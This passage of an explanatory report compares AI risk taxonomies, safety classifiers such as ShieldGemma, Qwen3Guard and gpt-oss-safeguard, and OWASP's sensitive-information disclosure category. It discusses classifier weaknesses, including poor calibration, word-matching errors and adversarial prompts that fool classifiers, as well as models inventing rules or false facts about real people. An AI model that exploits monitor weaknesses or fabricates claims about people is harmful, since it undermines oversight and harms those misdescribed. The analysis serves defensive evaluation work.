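| Dangerous or violent content | Credo AI | Related | Related |

Granite Guardian is IBM's own safety classifier, and Credo AI is a company that sells tools for AI governance.

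The close match with NIST's category of obscene and abusive content is the most misleading link in the table, because that category covers images despite its name. Chaining the two close matches would also make NIST's two categories interchangeable, although NIST deliberately keeps them apart. IBM's data also lists a close match between NIST's dangerous content and AILuminate's hate category. Adding that match to the chain would make a test for hateful text appear to cover abusive images.

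Several of the matches labelled "related" could be more specific. MIT's subdomain 1.2 includes nearly everything in IBM's definition and adds dangerous advice, so it is the wider category. Granite Guardian's profanity category covers swear words and crude expressions but excludes slurs against groups, so it is only part of toxic output. Mapping Commons advises reserving "related" for direct counterparts of a different kind, such as an apple and an apple tree. IBM uses the label much more loosely, so a company can't tell from it whether a test covers all of toxic output, part of it or none.

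The three links to MIT's labels show that "related" can mean very little. One links toxic output to the label for risks that occur after a company has deployed a model. That label also has related matches with 40 other risks in IBM's atlas, including the effects of AI on jobs and on the environment. Anyone who followed the links through this label would connect toxic output to all 40.

### Missing and mistaken links

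The toxic-output entry includes AILuminate's categories for violent crimes and sex-related crimes but not its hate category, although IBM's definition of toxic output begins with hateful content. A company that followed only these direct links would test whether its chatbot helps people commit assault, but not whether it demeans people for their religion. It could also miss output like the courteous sentence that calls an ethnic group less intelligent than others (B).

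This looks like an oversight, because IBM links the hate category to neighbouring risks. IBM lists it as a related match for MIT's subdomain 1.2, and as both a close and a related match for NIST's dangerous content. W3C's rules permit using both labels, but doing so leaves a user unsure how strong the link is.

IBM also links AILuminate's violent crimes to sensitive-information disclosure, a category in OWASP's list of security risks for language model applications that concerns the leaking of private or confidential data. One text can fall under both categories, such as a threat that includes the victim's address (F). But W3C intends these relations for links that follow from the meaning of the two concepts, and two categories are not linked in meaning just because one text can fall under both. It is even harder to explain why the violent-crimes entry has a related match with Granite Guardian's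 groundedness category, which concerns whether an answer is supported by the documents given to the model.

The software company Akka publishes a smaller crosswalk between AILuminate and OWASP for its own testing product. Akka's *Hazard reference* includes only categories that "clearly overlap". It links sensitive-information disclosure to AILuminate's privacy and intellectual property categories, and does not link violent crimes to any OWASP category. Akka is a vendor describing its own product, but its choices fit the definitions better here.

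Crosswalks can also change a category by rewording it. In IBM's data, ShieldGemma's harassment policy covers content that harasses "individuals or groups", whereas the policy in the ShieldGemma paper concerns abuse of another individual. An insult to all journalists is therefore harassment only in IBM's version, and it isn't hate speech in either, because a profession is not a protected characteristic. A company that relied on IBM's wording would expect ShieldGemma to flag this insult, though Google did not write the policy to cover it. IBM's version also mentions "persistent unwanted contact", which a classifier can't detect from a single message. Akka's list of AILuminate hazards similarly differs from the twelve categories that Ghosh and colleagues set out, because it adds elections and leaves out sexual content.

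The data also has smaller faults, which suggest that nobody cleaned it up as it grew. The entry for MIT's subdomain 1.2 lists the hate category twice and includes intellectual property, which has no obvious connection with toxic content. ShieldGemma's harassment policy is recorded as a related match for over- or under-reliance on AI.

These details date from November 2025. PyPI, the public library of Python software, lists a newer version of IBM's software, released on 23 April 2026. IBM may have corrected some of the links since the notebook run, so anyone using the crosswalk should check the links in their own version.

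New editions of a framework cause errors too. A page in the 2025 AI Risk Atlas paper links hallucination to OWASP's risk number 9, which was "overreliance" in the edition it cites. In the 2025 edition, which Akka uses, number 9 is "misinformation". OWASP (2026) has since published another edition with new rankings. A crosswalk therefore has to record the edition as well as the number, as IBM does in its link to sensitive-information disclosure.

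### From a violence test to data leakage

The mistaken OWASP link could lead a company to claim it has run a test when it hasn't. Suppose the company must show a customer that it has tested its chatbot for sensitive-information disclosure. An employee looks up OWASP's category for this and finds AILuminate's violent crimes category listed as a related risk. The company already has a good result on AILuminate's violence prompts, so the employee records sensitive-information disclosure as tested.

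Those prompts give a chatbot little reason to look up a customer's details, so a chatbot that would reveal a private person's home address (E) to anyone who asked could still do well on them.

A single wrong link is enough for this mistake, and a second link extends it. Toxic output is related to violent crimes, and violent crimes to sensitive-information disclosure:

toxic output → violent crimes → sensitive-information disclosure

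Someone who treats "related" as "covered by" could then present a toxicity test as evidence about data leakage. A hurried person or a language model filling in a form might make this mistake, though a program that applied W3C's rules would not. The function in IBM's notebook makes the mistake easier to make because it returns close and related matches in one list.

### The case for loose links

IBM's main purpose in matching frameworks is to help companies find risks and responses they might otherwise overlook. In *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a user describes a planned application, such as a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms, and a language model suggests which risks apply. The user reviews the suggestions and can open each risk to see related ones in other frameworks, along with tests and ways to reduce the risk.

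Loose links are useful for this kind of search because an irrelevant suggestion takes only a few minutes to discard, while a missing one might never be noticed. In the notebook, toxic output has no recommended actions of its own, so IBM collects the actions attached to its matches. This gives a list of 47, of which 36 are distinct. One, which is plainly relevant, recommends that a company consider offensive and discriminatory output when it decides how much risk a system poses. Three come only from NIST's category about imagery and may not apply to a text-only chatbot.

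Mapping Commons defends this approach in general terms. It argues that people should judge links by their fitness for a purpose, and that for search "a few bad mappings are better than having none". It estimates that a quick check of a proposed link takes 10 to 100 seconds, while a careful review for decisions that depend on accuracy takes 10 to 30 minutes. At those rates, the 13 links of the toxic-output entry would take 2 to 22 minutes to check quickly and about 2 to 6.5 hours to review carefully. IBM's atlas has 67 risks, so a careful review of the whole crosswalk would be a substantial project.

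The defence is much weaker when a company uses the links as evidence. IBM's *Concepts* also recommends AI Atlas Nexus for compliance questionnaires, where a language model can use its content to draft answers. A wrong link there can lead the company to make a false statement to a customer or regulator, which is more serious than wasting some of a user's time with a bad search result. Companies could reasonably use the same crosswalk for both tasks if they carefully reviewed every link that supports a claim of compliance.

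IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes three ways to link risks in different taxonomies. A person can write the links by hand, software can propose risks whose descriptions have similar meanings, or a language model can judge whether two risks are related. IBM calls human verification of the results "essential". The entries in the notebook don't show how each link was made, so a user can't tell from them whether a person or a program first connected violent crimes with data leakage.

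Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to their online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but neither shows how accurate the links are, and they give no error rate. To estimate one, researchers could have several people independently match a sample of categories, measure how often they agree, and compare the crosswalk with their answers. Precision would be the share of IBM's links that the reviewers accept, and the link from violent crimes to data leakage would probably lower it. Recall would be the share of the reviewers' links that IBM includes, and the missing link from toxic output to hate would lower it.

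## How ShieldGemma and other safety classifiers apply a definition

Once a company has chosen its categories, it needs to apply them to far more conversations than people could read. A safety classifier does this automatically. It is usually a language model trained to judge text instead of chatting.

Perspective receives a single comment and returns scores for the attributes that Jigsaw built into it. A safety classifier typically receives a user's prompt, a chatbot's response and a policy prompt, which is the written definition of a violation. Users can therefore read the definition and, with some classifiers, replace it.

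### Judging prompts and responses

Prompts and responses need different rules. Google's rules for its classifier ShieldGemma prohibit prompts that contain or request harmful content, but prohibit responses only if they contain it. A polite request for a racist joke therefore breaks the rule for prompts, while a response that refuses to write the joke follows the rule for responses.

The classifier also uses the prompt when classifying the response. "Yes, you should do it tonight" is harmless in reply to a question about booking a holiday but dangerous in reply to one about suicide. Perspective would give the sentence the same score in both cases, because its input is only the sentence.

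Developers also have to decide when to run the classifier. OpenAI's moderation service scores the prompt and the response separately, and returns the response's scores only after the chatbot has finished writing. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from Alibaba with a version that checks a response token by token, so that a developer can stop it midway. The Qwen Team reports only a modest loss of accuracy. Early stopping could still cut off a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it (G), if the slur comes before the condemnation.

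### ShieldGemma's six policies

Google released ShieldGemma in 2024 in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The following table gives shortened versions of the six policies Google wrote for it.

| Policy | What it prohibits | Example texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit information | Lewd content, except medical terms and sex education | None |
| Hate speech | Slurs, calls for violence, and dehumanising or belittling people for a protected characteristic | B, the courteous slight on an ethnic group |
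| Dangerous content | Content that harms oneself or others, such as instructions for suicide or explosives | D, the gentle encouragement to self-harm |
| Harassment | Malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive content that targets another individual | C, the insult to the user, and F, the threat |
| Violence | Shocking or gratuitous depictions of death and injury | None |
| Obscenity and profanity | Vulgar, profane or otherwise inappropriate language | A, the friendly remark with a swear word |

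None of the six covers the neutral sentence that gives a private person's home address (E).

Google trained ShieldGemma on all six policies but reports results for only four, leaving out violence and obscenity because the test set has few examples of them. It has 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, compared with 895 of hate speech and at least 239 for each of the other three reported harms. Google generated text to target the four main harms, so examples of the other two turned up mostly by accident. A company that wants to filter swearing can't tell from the *ShieldGemma* paper how well the classifier would detect it.

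Google also uses two versions of the hate-speech policy. The full version includes age, veteran status, gender identity and "any other protected status" among the protected characteristics. The version in the published policy prompt omits these and lists only eight characteristics. It also drops the words about belittling people, and prohibits content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate".

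The shorter wording changes what the definition covers. B plainly belittles an ethnic group, but readers could disagree about whether a courteous sentence expresses hate. G passes easily under the short version because it doesn't promote hate, but the full version gives racial slurs as an example of hate speech and makes an exception only for positive references to a group. Google's raters and the finished classifier may therefore have applied somewhat different definitions.

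Google's next version, ShieldGemma 2, moderates images, as Stepanov and Smechov (2026) note in *Opir*. It doesn't replace the 2024 models for checking text.

### How Google made the training data

Google generated most of the text with language models, mainly its own Gemini. It had a model list topics, kinds of harm and uses such as emails or reports, then asked for prompts that combined them. For example, given chefs, stereotypes, a report, hate speech and the United Kingdom, the model wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. This isn't really hate speech, because chefs are not a protected group. Google therefore had human raters choose the labels instead of using the intended harm as the label.

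This method produced 100,000 texts, half of them prompts alone and half prompts with responses. Google added 20,000 more that models had written to be harder or more varied, and 14,000 from Anthropic's public collection of conversations. It then cut the total to 15,000 to save the raters' time.

To choose which texts to label, Google grouped similar texts into clusters and used an older model, Gemma 1, to estimate how likely each text was to break a policy. It preferred texts with an estimate near 0.5, because a classifier learns more from labels on uncertain cases. It also kept 10% of the texts about which Gemma 1 was confident, in case the model was wrong, and drew from the clusters in turn to avoid near-duplicates.

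Three raters judged each text, and the majority decided the label. Google used 10,500 texts for training and 4,500 for testing. Because Google picked borderline cases on purpose, ordinary conversations are probably easier to classify than the test set. They also contain far fewer violations, which lowers the classifier's precision.

To stop the classifier from judging a sentence by the group it mentions, Google then copied training texts, swapped one identity for another, such as a different nationality, and gave each copy the original label. People removed bad copies. The method assumes that a sentence is equally hateful whichever group it names, which is not always true, because a stereotype about one group may mean nothing when applied to another. Google acknowledges that swapping groups can still change the classifier's output.

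### From Yes or No to a score

During training, ShieldGemma received a text, one policy and the question of whether the text violates that policy. Google trained it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" to match the raters' label.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. ShieldGemma's score compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Let Y be the log-likelihood of "Yes", meaning the natural logarithm of its probability, and N the log-likelihood of "No". The score is

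P = (e^(Y/T) + α) / (e^(Y/T) + e^(N/T) + 2α)

Developers can change T and α. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its tests, which makes the score the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Suppose that Y is −0.5 and N is −1.0. The probability of "Yes" is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and that of "No" is e^(−1.0), or 0.37. The remaining 0.02 or so belongs to other tokens, which the formula ignores. The score is

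P = 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.368) = 0.62

Raising T or α moves the score towards 0.5. With T = 2 the same text scores 0.56, and with T = 1 and α = 0.1 it scores 0.60. Neither setting can move a score across 0.5.

A developer runs ShieldGemma once for each policy. Google uses the highest score as the overall score, so a text that scores 0.2 for hate, 0.8 for harassment and 0.1 for everything else gets 0.8. The instructions also include a request for the model to explain its answer after "Yes" or "No", but Google strongly advises developers to use only the score, because it hasn't trained ShieldGemma to be safe in conversation.

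### GPT-4's confusion of hate with harassment

Google gave the same task to GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI that was not specially trained for it. GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate-speech texts as harassment too. When Google tests for one harm, it counts texts labelled only with other harms as harmless, so GPT-4 is marked wrong if it calls a text harassment that the raters labelled only as hate.

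Most of these were real mistakes by the raters' standard, because only 141 texts in the test set had labels for more than one harm. Even if all 141 combined hate with harassment, they would make up 16% of the hate speech. Google's definitions also support separating the two, since harassment has to target another individual, while hate speech can target a whole group.

Standards other than the raters' are also reasonable. A racist insult to a particular person is both hateful and harassing under almost any definition. Google's examples of harassment include denying tragic events and disparaging victims of violence, which often means attacking a group. GPT-4 may have used "harassment" in its wider, everyday sense.

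The confusion matters to someone who counts hateful text and harassment separately, but not to a company that blocks both. If a chatbot produced 100 hateful replies and no other harassment, a report based on GPT-4's labels could show 76 cases of harassment as well.

### Whether a score is a probability

A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 62 of every 100 texts with that score break the policy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the calibration of nine safety classifiers on 12 benchmarks. They calculated the probabilities using Google's method with T = 1 and α = 0.

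Their measure is expected calibration error. It sorts a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of whichever verdict it gave, safe or unsafe. For each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

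Suppose a classifier gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, and 60 of them (75%) are right. It gives another 20 with 65% confidence, and 13 of them (65%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first bin and zero in the second. Since the first bin holds 80% of the verdicts, the calibration error is 0.8 × 20, or 16 points.

Real classifiers were calibrated about as badly as this one. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Several classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts written to trick the classifiers. On these, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a classifier can be right most of the time and still give unreliable confidence scores.

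Overconfidence also makes a threshold less useful, because moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few verdicts if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. One remedy is temperature scaling, which sets T so that the scores match the error rate on a labelled sample. If Y exceeds N by 4, the score is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 4. Temperature scaling helped most with responses. For prompts, a method that corrects a model's general bias towards one answer worked better, and it needs no labelled sample.

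The team didn't test ShieldGemma, but the model produces scores in the same way, so a developer should check them on labelled conversations from the product before treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance. Google recommends adjusting the threshold to the application because ShieldGemma may flag too much.

### What other classifiers look for

According to Stepanov and Smechov, Meta's Llama Guard pioneered this kind of classifier with six categories, and later versions have more. IBM's Granite Guardian looks for profanity and other harms, and for unsupported answers. The next table compares classifiers whose developers publish detailed lists of categories. The newest is Opir, which Stepanov and Smechov released in May 2026.

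| Classifier | Main categories | Profanity | Plain insults | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 6 | Yes, but without reported results | Under harassment | No |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | No | Under harassment | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 9 | Perhaps, as "offensive language" | Under unethical acts | Yes |
| LionGuard 2 | 6 | No | Own category | No |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 25 | Yes | Under threats, bullying and harassment | Yes |
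| Opir | 16 | No main category | Under toxicity | Yes, with intellectual property |

All six classifiers cover plain insults, which AILuminate's hazards leave out. Their developers disagree more about swearing and personal information. Even a classifier with a category for personal information can't always determine whether an address is secret.

Here too, categories with similar names differ in what they cover. OpenAI's current guide defines hate using the same eight characteristics and almost the same words as ShieldGemma's policy prompt. But OpenAI's harassment category covers "any target", and under the guide, hateful content about chess players belongs there. OpenAI therefore counts an insult to all journalists as harassment, while ShieldGemma's policy doesn't cover it.

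Opir uses "toxicity" for harassment, hate, threats, graphic content and psychological abuse. Self-harm is a separate category, so D isn't toxic in Opir's sense. Opir's 996 labels, arranged in three levels, include some for harmless text on sensitive subjects, such as counterspeech. A text like G therefore has its own label, and the classifier can learn what such sentences look like. Other classifiers only label G as not being a violation.

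A classifier may detect some of its listed categories poorly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Sexual content scores 0.950 and harassment 0.832. Threatening harassment (0.637) and instructions or encouragement to self-harm (0.673) score lowest, and these categories cover F and D, the texts that a company would least like to miss. The gap may overstate how much worse the classifier is at detecting them, because rare categories tend to score lower on this measure.

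OpenAI also warns that a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not to block text automatically.

### Severity levels and controversial texts

Some texts are unacceptable in one product and fine in another. A classifier can allow for this with more than two verdicts. Tan and colleagues gave four of LionGuard 2's six categories two levels of severity. One is hate, with its split between discriminatory statements and hate speech. The other three are:

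| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Acts of self-harm, including suicide |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for children | Unsuitable at any age |
| Misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Against the law |

Insults and violence have a single level. An application for adults could allow level 1 of the sexual category and block level 2. The misconduct category depends most on local norms, because Singapore's laws and ideas of what is socially acceptable differ from those of other countries. The developers recommend that others start from a list that fits their own use.

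LionGuard 2 learns its definition entirely from labelled texts rather than a written policy, using a small network that Tan and colleagues can retrain in under two minutes. The classifier gives an overall verdict of safe or unsafe separately from the category scores. The two contradict each other in about 4% of texts, and a user might see a text flagged as unsafe with no category to explain it. The team keeps the separate verdict because it improves F1.

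Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Its policy defines controversial content as text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A developer can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial text, so it labelled them automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, the first with a larger share of safe examples and the second with a larger share of unsafe ones. The first became more permissive. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked the examples they disagreed on as "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

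This is a clever way to find borderline texts, but it doesn't measure what the definition describes, because nobody asked people with different standards which texts they would dispute. Two models that differ only in their mix of training examples may agree about a joke that people in Texas and Tehran would judge differently, and disagree about a sentence that is just badly written.

The two modes help with tests that use different definitions. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode. On Nvidia's Aegis test, it had 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each test in its headline average of 90.0% on English prompts. With one mode throughout, the average would be about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a rival model. A company that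 knows its own standard can choose a mode in advance, but it needs some labelled examples to find out which one fits.

### Classifiers that accept any written policy

A fixed list of categories will never suit everyone. For example, a gaming forum may want to remove posts about cheating, which no general classifier covers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier for such cases. The developer submits a written policy with the text, and the model reasons step by step before it gives a verdict. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so any change to the policy requires new labels and retraining, whereas a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the written policy instead.

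OpenAI tested the two versions, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, by giving them several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger version was correct for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each.

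On ToxicChat, with a short policy written for the test, the two versions had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them on a complex risk, and that reasoning is too slow and expensive to use on every message on a large platform. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need a closer look. The written reasoning can also contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the right rule.

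In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0, the gaming company Roblox's moderation model, on about 384,000 examples from several sources. They kept each source's categories instead of merging them, so that the model would learn to apply whatever list of categories it received. Roblox's own list includes unusual categories, such as directing users to other platforms and asking for donations.

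On a test of these categories, Roblox Guard had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. But when Nandwana and colleagues trained the model without the examples they had generated from Roblox's policies, its score fell to 20.3%, so most of its success on this test came from those examples. On a test by OpenAI, with more common categories, Roblox Guard got 70.3%, behind Llama Guard 3's 79.4%. These results are only modest evidence that the model can adapt to a new list of categories, so a company with unusual rules should expect to generate some training examples of its own.

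### Long policies and changed policies

Real policies contain many rules, some with exceptions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply such policies. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user has mentioned a certain purpose. The third replaces familiar ideas with invented ones that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The model has to identify exactly which rules a conversation breaks, usually about six.

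| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest general models in the test, and models released since may do better. The scoring is also strict, because an answer that gets even one of the 16 rules wrong counts as wrong. Experts who reviewed a sample of the benchmark's labels agreed with more than 90% of them, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be right.

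The last two rows are the most useful to compare. gpt-oss-safeguard did far better on rules with exceptions when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with its exceptions. The model could interpret the rules but had trouble finding the relevant ones in a long document. A developer can get much of this benefit by splitting a policy into short questions, as Google does with ShieldGemma, though the model then has to run more often.

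Zhang and colleagues also found that when models made errors on independent rules, a common cause was matching words instead of meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot endorsed it. Hate-speech classifiers made the same mistake with sentences like G in 2020, and models given a written policy still make it.

Accuracy alone can't show that a classifier is following the policy in its prompt. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, trained a safety classifier for Chinese text with and without written rules in the prompt. It was right 85.34% of the time with the rules and 86.48% without them. They concluded that the model had learned the rules from its training examples. Such a classifier might well keep applying the old definition after someone edited the prompt.

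Google's evidence also leaves it unclear whether ShieldGemma applies the definition it is given. Google tested the model on an OpenAI dataset, using OpenAI's definitions in place of its own, and the model did well. But the two companies' definitions overlap so much that a model still applying Google's could get most answers right.

A better test keeps the input the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict changes too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images, with ShieldGemma 2 among the models tested. For text, one could submit A under a policy that prohibits all swearing and again under one that prohibits only hostile swearing. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) included such pairs in the training data for a classifier of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks, using policies of 1 to 100 rules. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the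 time on the paper's own test and 71.8% on an outside test, DynaBench. The lower score may be partly because DynaBench includes a different kind of rule, such as never using emojis.

Other papers from 2026 aim to reduce the computation needed to apply custom policies. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) compressed a model's reasoning into ten internal steps that it doesn't write out. Their classifier had an average accuracy of 84.5% and ran about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in words. A classifier from the bank Capital One, which Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) also call *AdaGuard*, estimates how difficult a case is and reasons at length only when necessary. If these gains hold up in use, the computation that custom policies require will become a weaker argument for fixed categories.

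### Flexibility and a fixed definition

A written policy solves one of the main problems with Perspective. Its users couldn't read the definition the classifier had in effect learned, and they couldn't keep an old version when Jigsaw retrained it. ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models that anyone can download, so a company can store the model and the policy together and repeat a test exactly, years later. Users of OpenAI's moderation service can be less certain of repeating a test, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it and warns that thresholds may need recalibration, although it also identifies the current model by a dated name.

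When organizations write their own policies for a classifier, they no longer share a definition of toxicity. Two companies could both report that gpt-oss-safeguard found 1% of their chatbot's replies toxic, even if one had written a policy against all profanity and the other a policy against hate speech alone. Knowing which classifier they used would give a reader almost no information about what it measured. Perspective scores had faults, but they at least referred to the same definition in every paper.

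OpenAI recommends revising a policy repeatedly to improve performance, which is sensible for a moderator who wants fewer mistakes. But because policies are easy to edit, a developer running an evaluation might be tempted to reword one until the chatbot passed. Other small choices can also affect scores. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, its score on the policies with invented concepts rose by 14.5 points on a more lenient measure than the one above.

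This flexibility is useful for moderation, because a children's game and a medical chatbot need different rules, but it is mostly a drawback when comparing models. A company can moderate with its own policy and test models with a published one that it commits to before the test begins. It should report the exact classifier model, the full text of the policy, the reasoning effort and the threshold, because changing any of them can turn a pass into a failure.

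## How disclosing sensitive information differs from toxic output, and where they overlap

Sensitive-information disclosure occurs when a system reveals personal, confidential or secret data to someone who should not receive it. A classifier that reads a prompt and a response can usually recognise an insult, but it has more trouble with a neutral sentence that gives a private person's home address (E). A shop's chatbot should be able to give customers their own address when they want to check a delivery, but it leaks a customer's data if it gives that address to a stranger.

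### OWASP's definition and ranking

*LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's 2025 list, defines the risk mainly by the kind of data disclosed. It covers personal and financial details, health records, business secrets, passwords and other credentials, and legal documents. It also covers a developer's own secrets, such as source code and training methods. In one of its scenarios, a user receives another user's personal data because nobody removed it from the material the system uses.

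Disclosure ranked sixth in OWASP's first list in 2023 and second in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. It remained second in the August 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives the newer definition, under which disclosure occurs when a system exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data "through an unauthorized channel". Whether sharing the data counts as disclosure therefore depends on the channel.

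A chatbot's visible reply is only one such channel. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, lists others in the new edition, including logs, retrieved passages and the instructions a model sends to other software. An AI agent could put a customer's address into a web search and then leave it out of its answer, so someone who checked only the answer would miss the leak. Toxicity is different because an insult that nobody reads does little harm.

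OWASP based three quarters of the 2026 ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the incident data came from public vulnerability databases. They supplied 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. For disclosure, the vote closely matched the incident data. This is good evidence that the problem practitioners worry about is real, but it doesn't show how often chatbots leak data. A vulnerability database records only flaws that someone found and reported, and a stranger who receives someone's address from a chatbot may have no reason to report it.

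The 2026 list has a separate entry, "hidden context exposure", for the instructions and other background text that a system gives a model but doesn't show to users. Revealing that a chatbot was instructed to be polite would fall under that entry alone. Invicti explains that if the hidden text contains a password, revealing it is also sensitive-information disclosure.

### Four sources of a private fact

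Suppose a chatbot writes that a named person lives at a certain address. It may have memorised the address, read it in a document, worked it out from clues or made it up. The sentence looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

Memorisation means that a model reproduces a passage from its training data exactly or almost exactly. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, points out in an issue brief that a model's parameters encode how likely one token is to follow others and don't store such passages as records in a table. A company therefore can't look up a person's entry and delete it, as it could in a customer database. It can remove private data before training, but web collections are hard to clean. SC Media reports that Truffle Security found over 12,000 live keys and other credentials in public training datasets. A model trained on these datasets wouldn't necessarily repeat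 the credentials.

A model can also disclose data from its context, the text it can read during a conversation, which may include the user's messages, saved notes from earlier chats and retrieved files. Text E is an example of this because it comes from a customer file. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant how to process a customer's refund. If the assistant has poor access controls, its answer may include customer details or internal notes that the employee didn't need. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks* explains that agents increase this risk because they may have wider access than the person using them.

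The third possibility is that a model correctly infers something sensitive about a person, such as their religion or sexual orientation, from what they write, even if its training data contains nothing about them. Laura Weidinger's group warned of this in 2022, in a passage reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Compromising privacy or security by correctly inferring sensitive information*. Staab and colleagues tested it in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by asking models to infer personal attributes, such as location and income, from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right for up to 85% of the attributes. Deleting names and addresses from the training data would not prevent this, because the clues are in the text the model is reading.

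Finally, a model may invent the fact. An invented address discloses nothing about the person it is attributed to, but it could send an angry stranger to someone else's home. Models often mix invented details with true ones. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT answer that falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false story easier to believe.

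### The frameworks' privacy categories

IBM's risk atlas divides disclosure by the kind of data. It places *Exposing personal information* (2025) in the privacy group and *Revealing confidential information risk for AI* (2025) in the intellectual property group. The two definitions are otherwise nearly the same. In both, the model's output may reveal data from the training material or the prompt.

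Neither definition specifies who receives the data. Read literally, both would cover a chatbot that repeats a user's own address in a letter the user asked it to write. A neighbouring entry, IBM's *Confidential information in data risk for AI* (2025), mentions "unauthorized users", which suggests that IBM assumes an unauthorized recipient elsewhere.

IBM's example of exposed personal information doesn't fit its definition either. A software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The leak was serious, but the model didn't generate the leaked text, so testing the model's answers could not have found the bug.

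NIST's single data privacy category covers the leakage and the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal or sensitive data, as well as de-anonymisation, which means working out whom supposedly anonymous data describes. NIST puts trade secrets in its intellectual property category, much as IBM does. NIST notes in a footnote that the sensitivity of data is "highly contextual". Data privacy is the only risk that NIST groups under all three of malfunctions, misuse and effects on society. For example, a chatbot can leak an address by accident, a stalker can use a chatbot to find an address, and a society can lose privacy as such searches become easy.

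The MIT AI Risk Repository has the widest definition. Its subdomain 2.1 includes obtaining, leaking or "correctly inferring" sensitive information, and mentions the loss of confidential intellectual property. Because the inference must be correct, invented facts belong in subdomain 3.1, which covers false or misleading information.

| Source of the private fact | OWASP, 2025 | IBM | NIST | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
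| Memorised training data | Disclosure | Exposing personal information | Data privacy | 2.1 |
| Data from the context | Disclosure | Exposing personal information | Data privacy | 2.1 |
| Correct inference | Not mentioned | Not in this entry | Data privacy, if it identifies someone in anonymous data | 2.1 |
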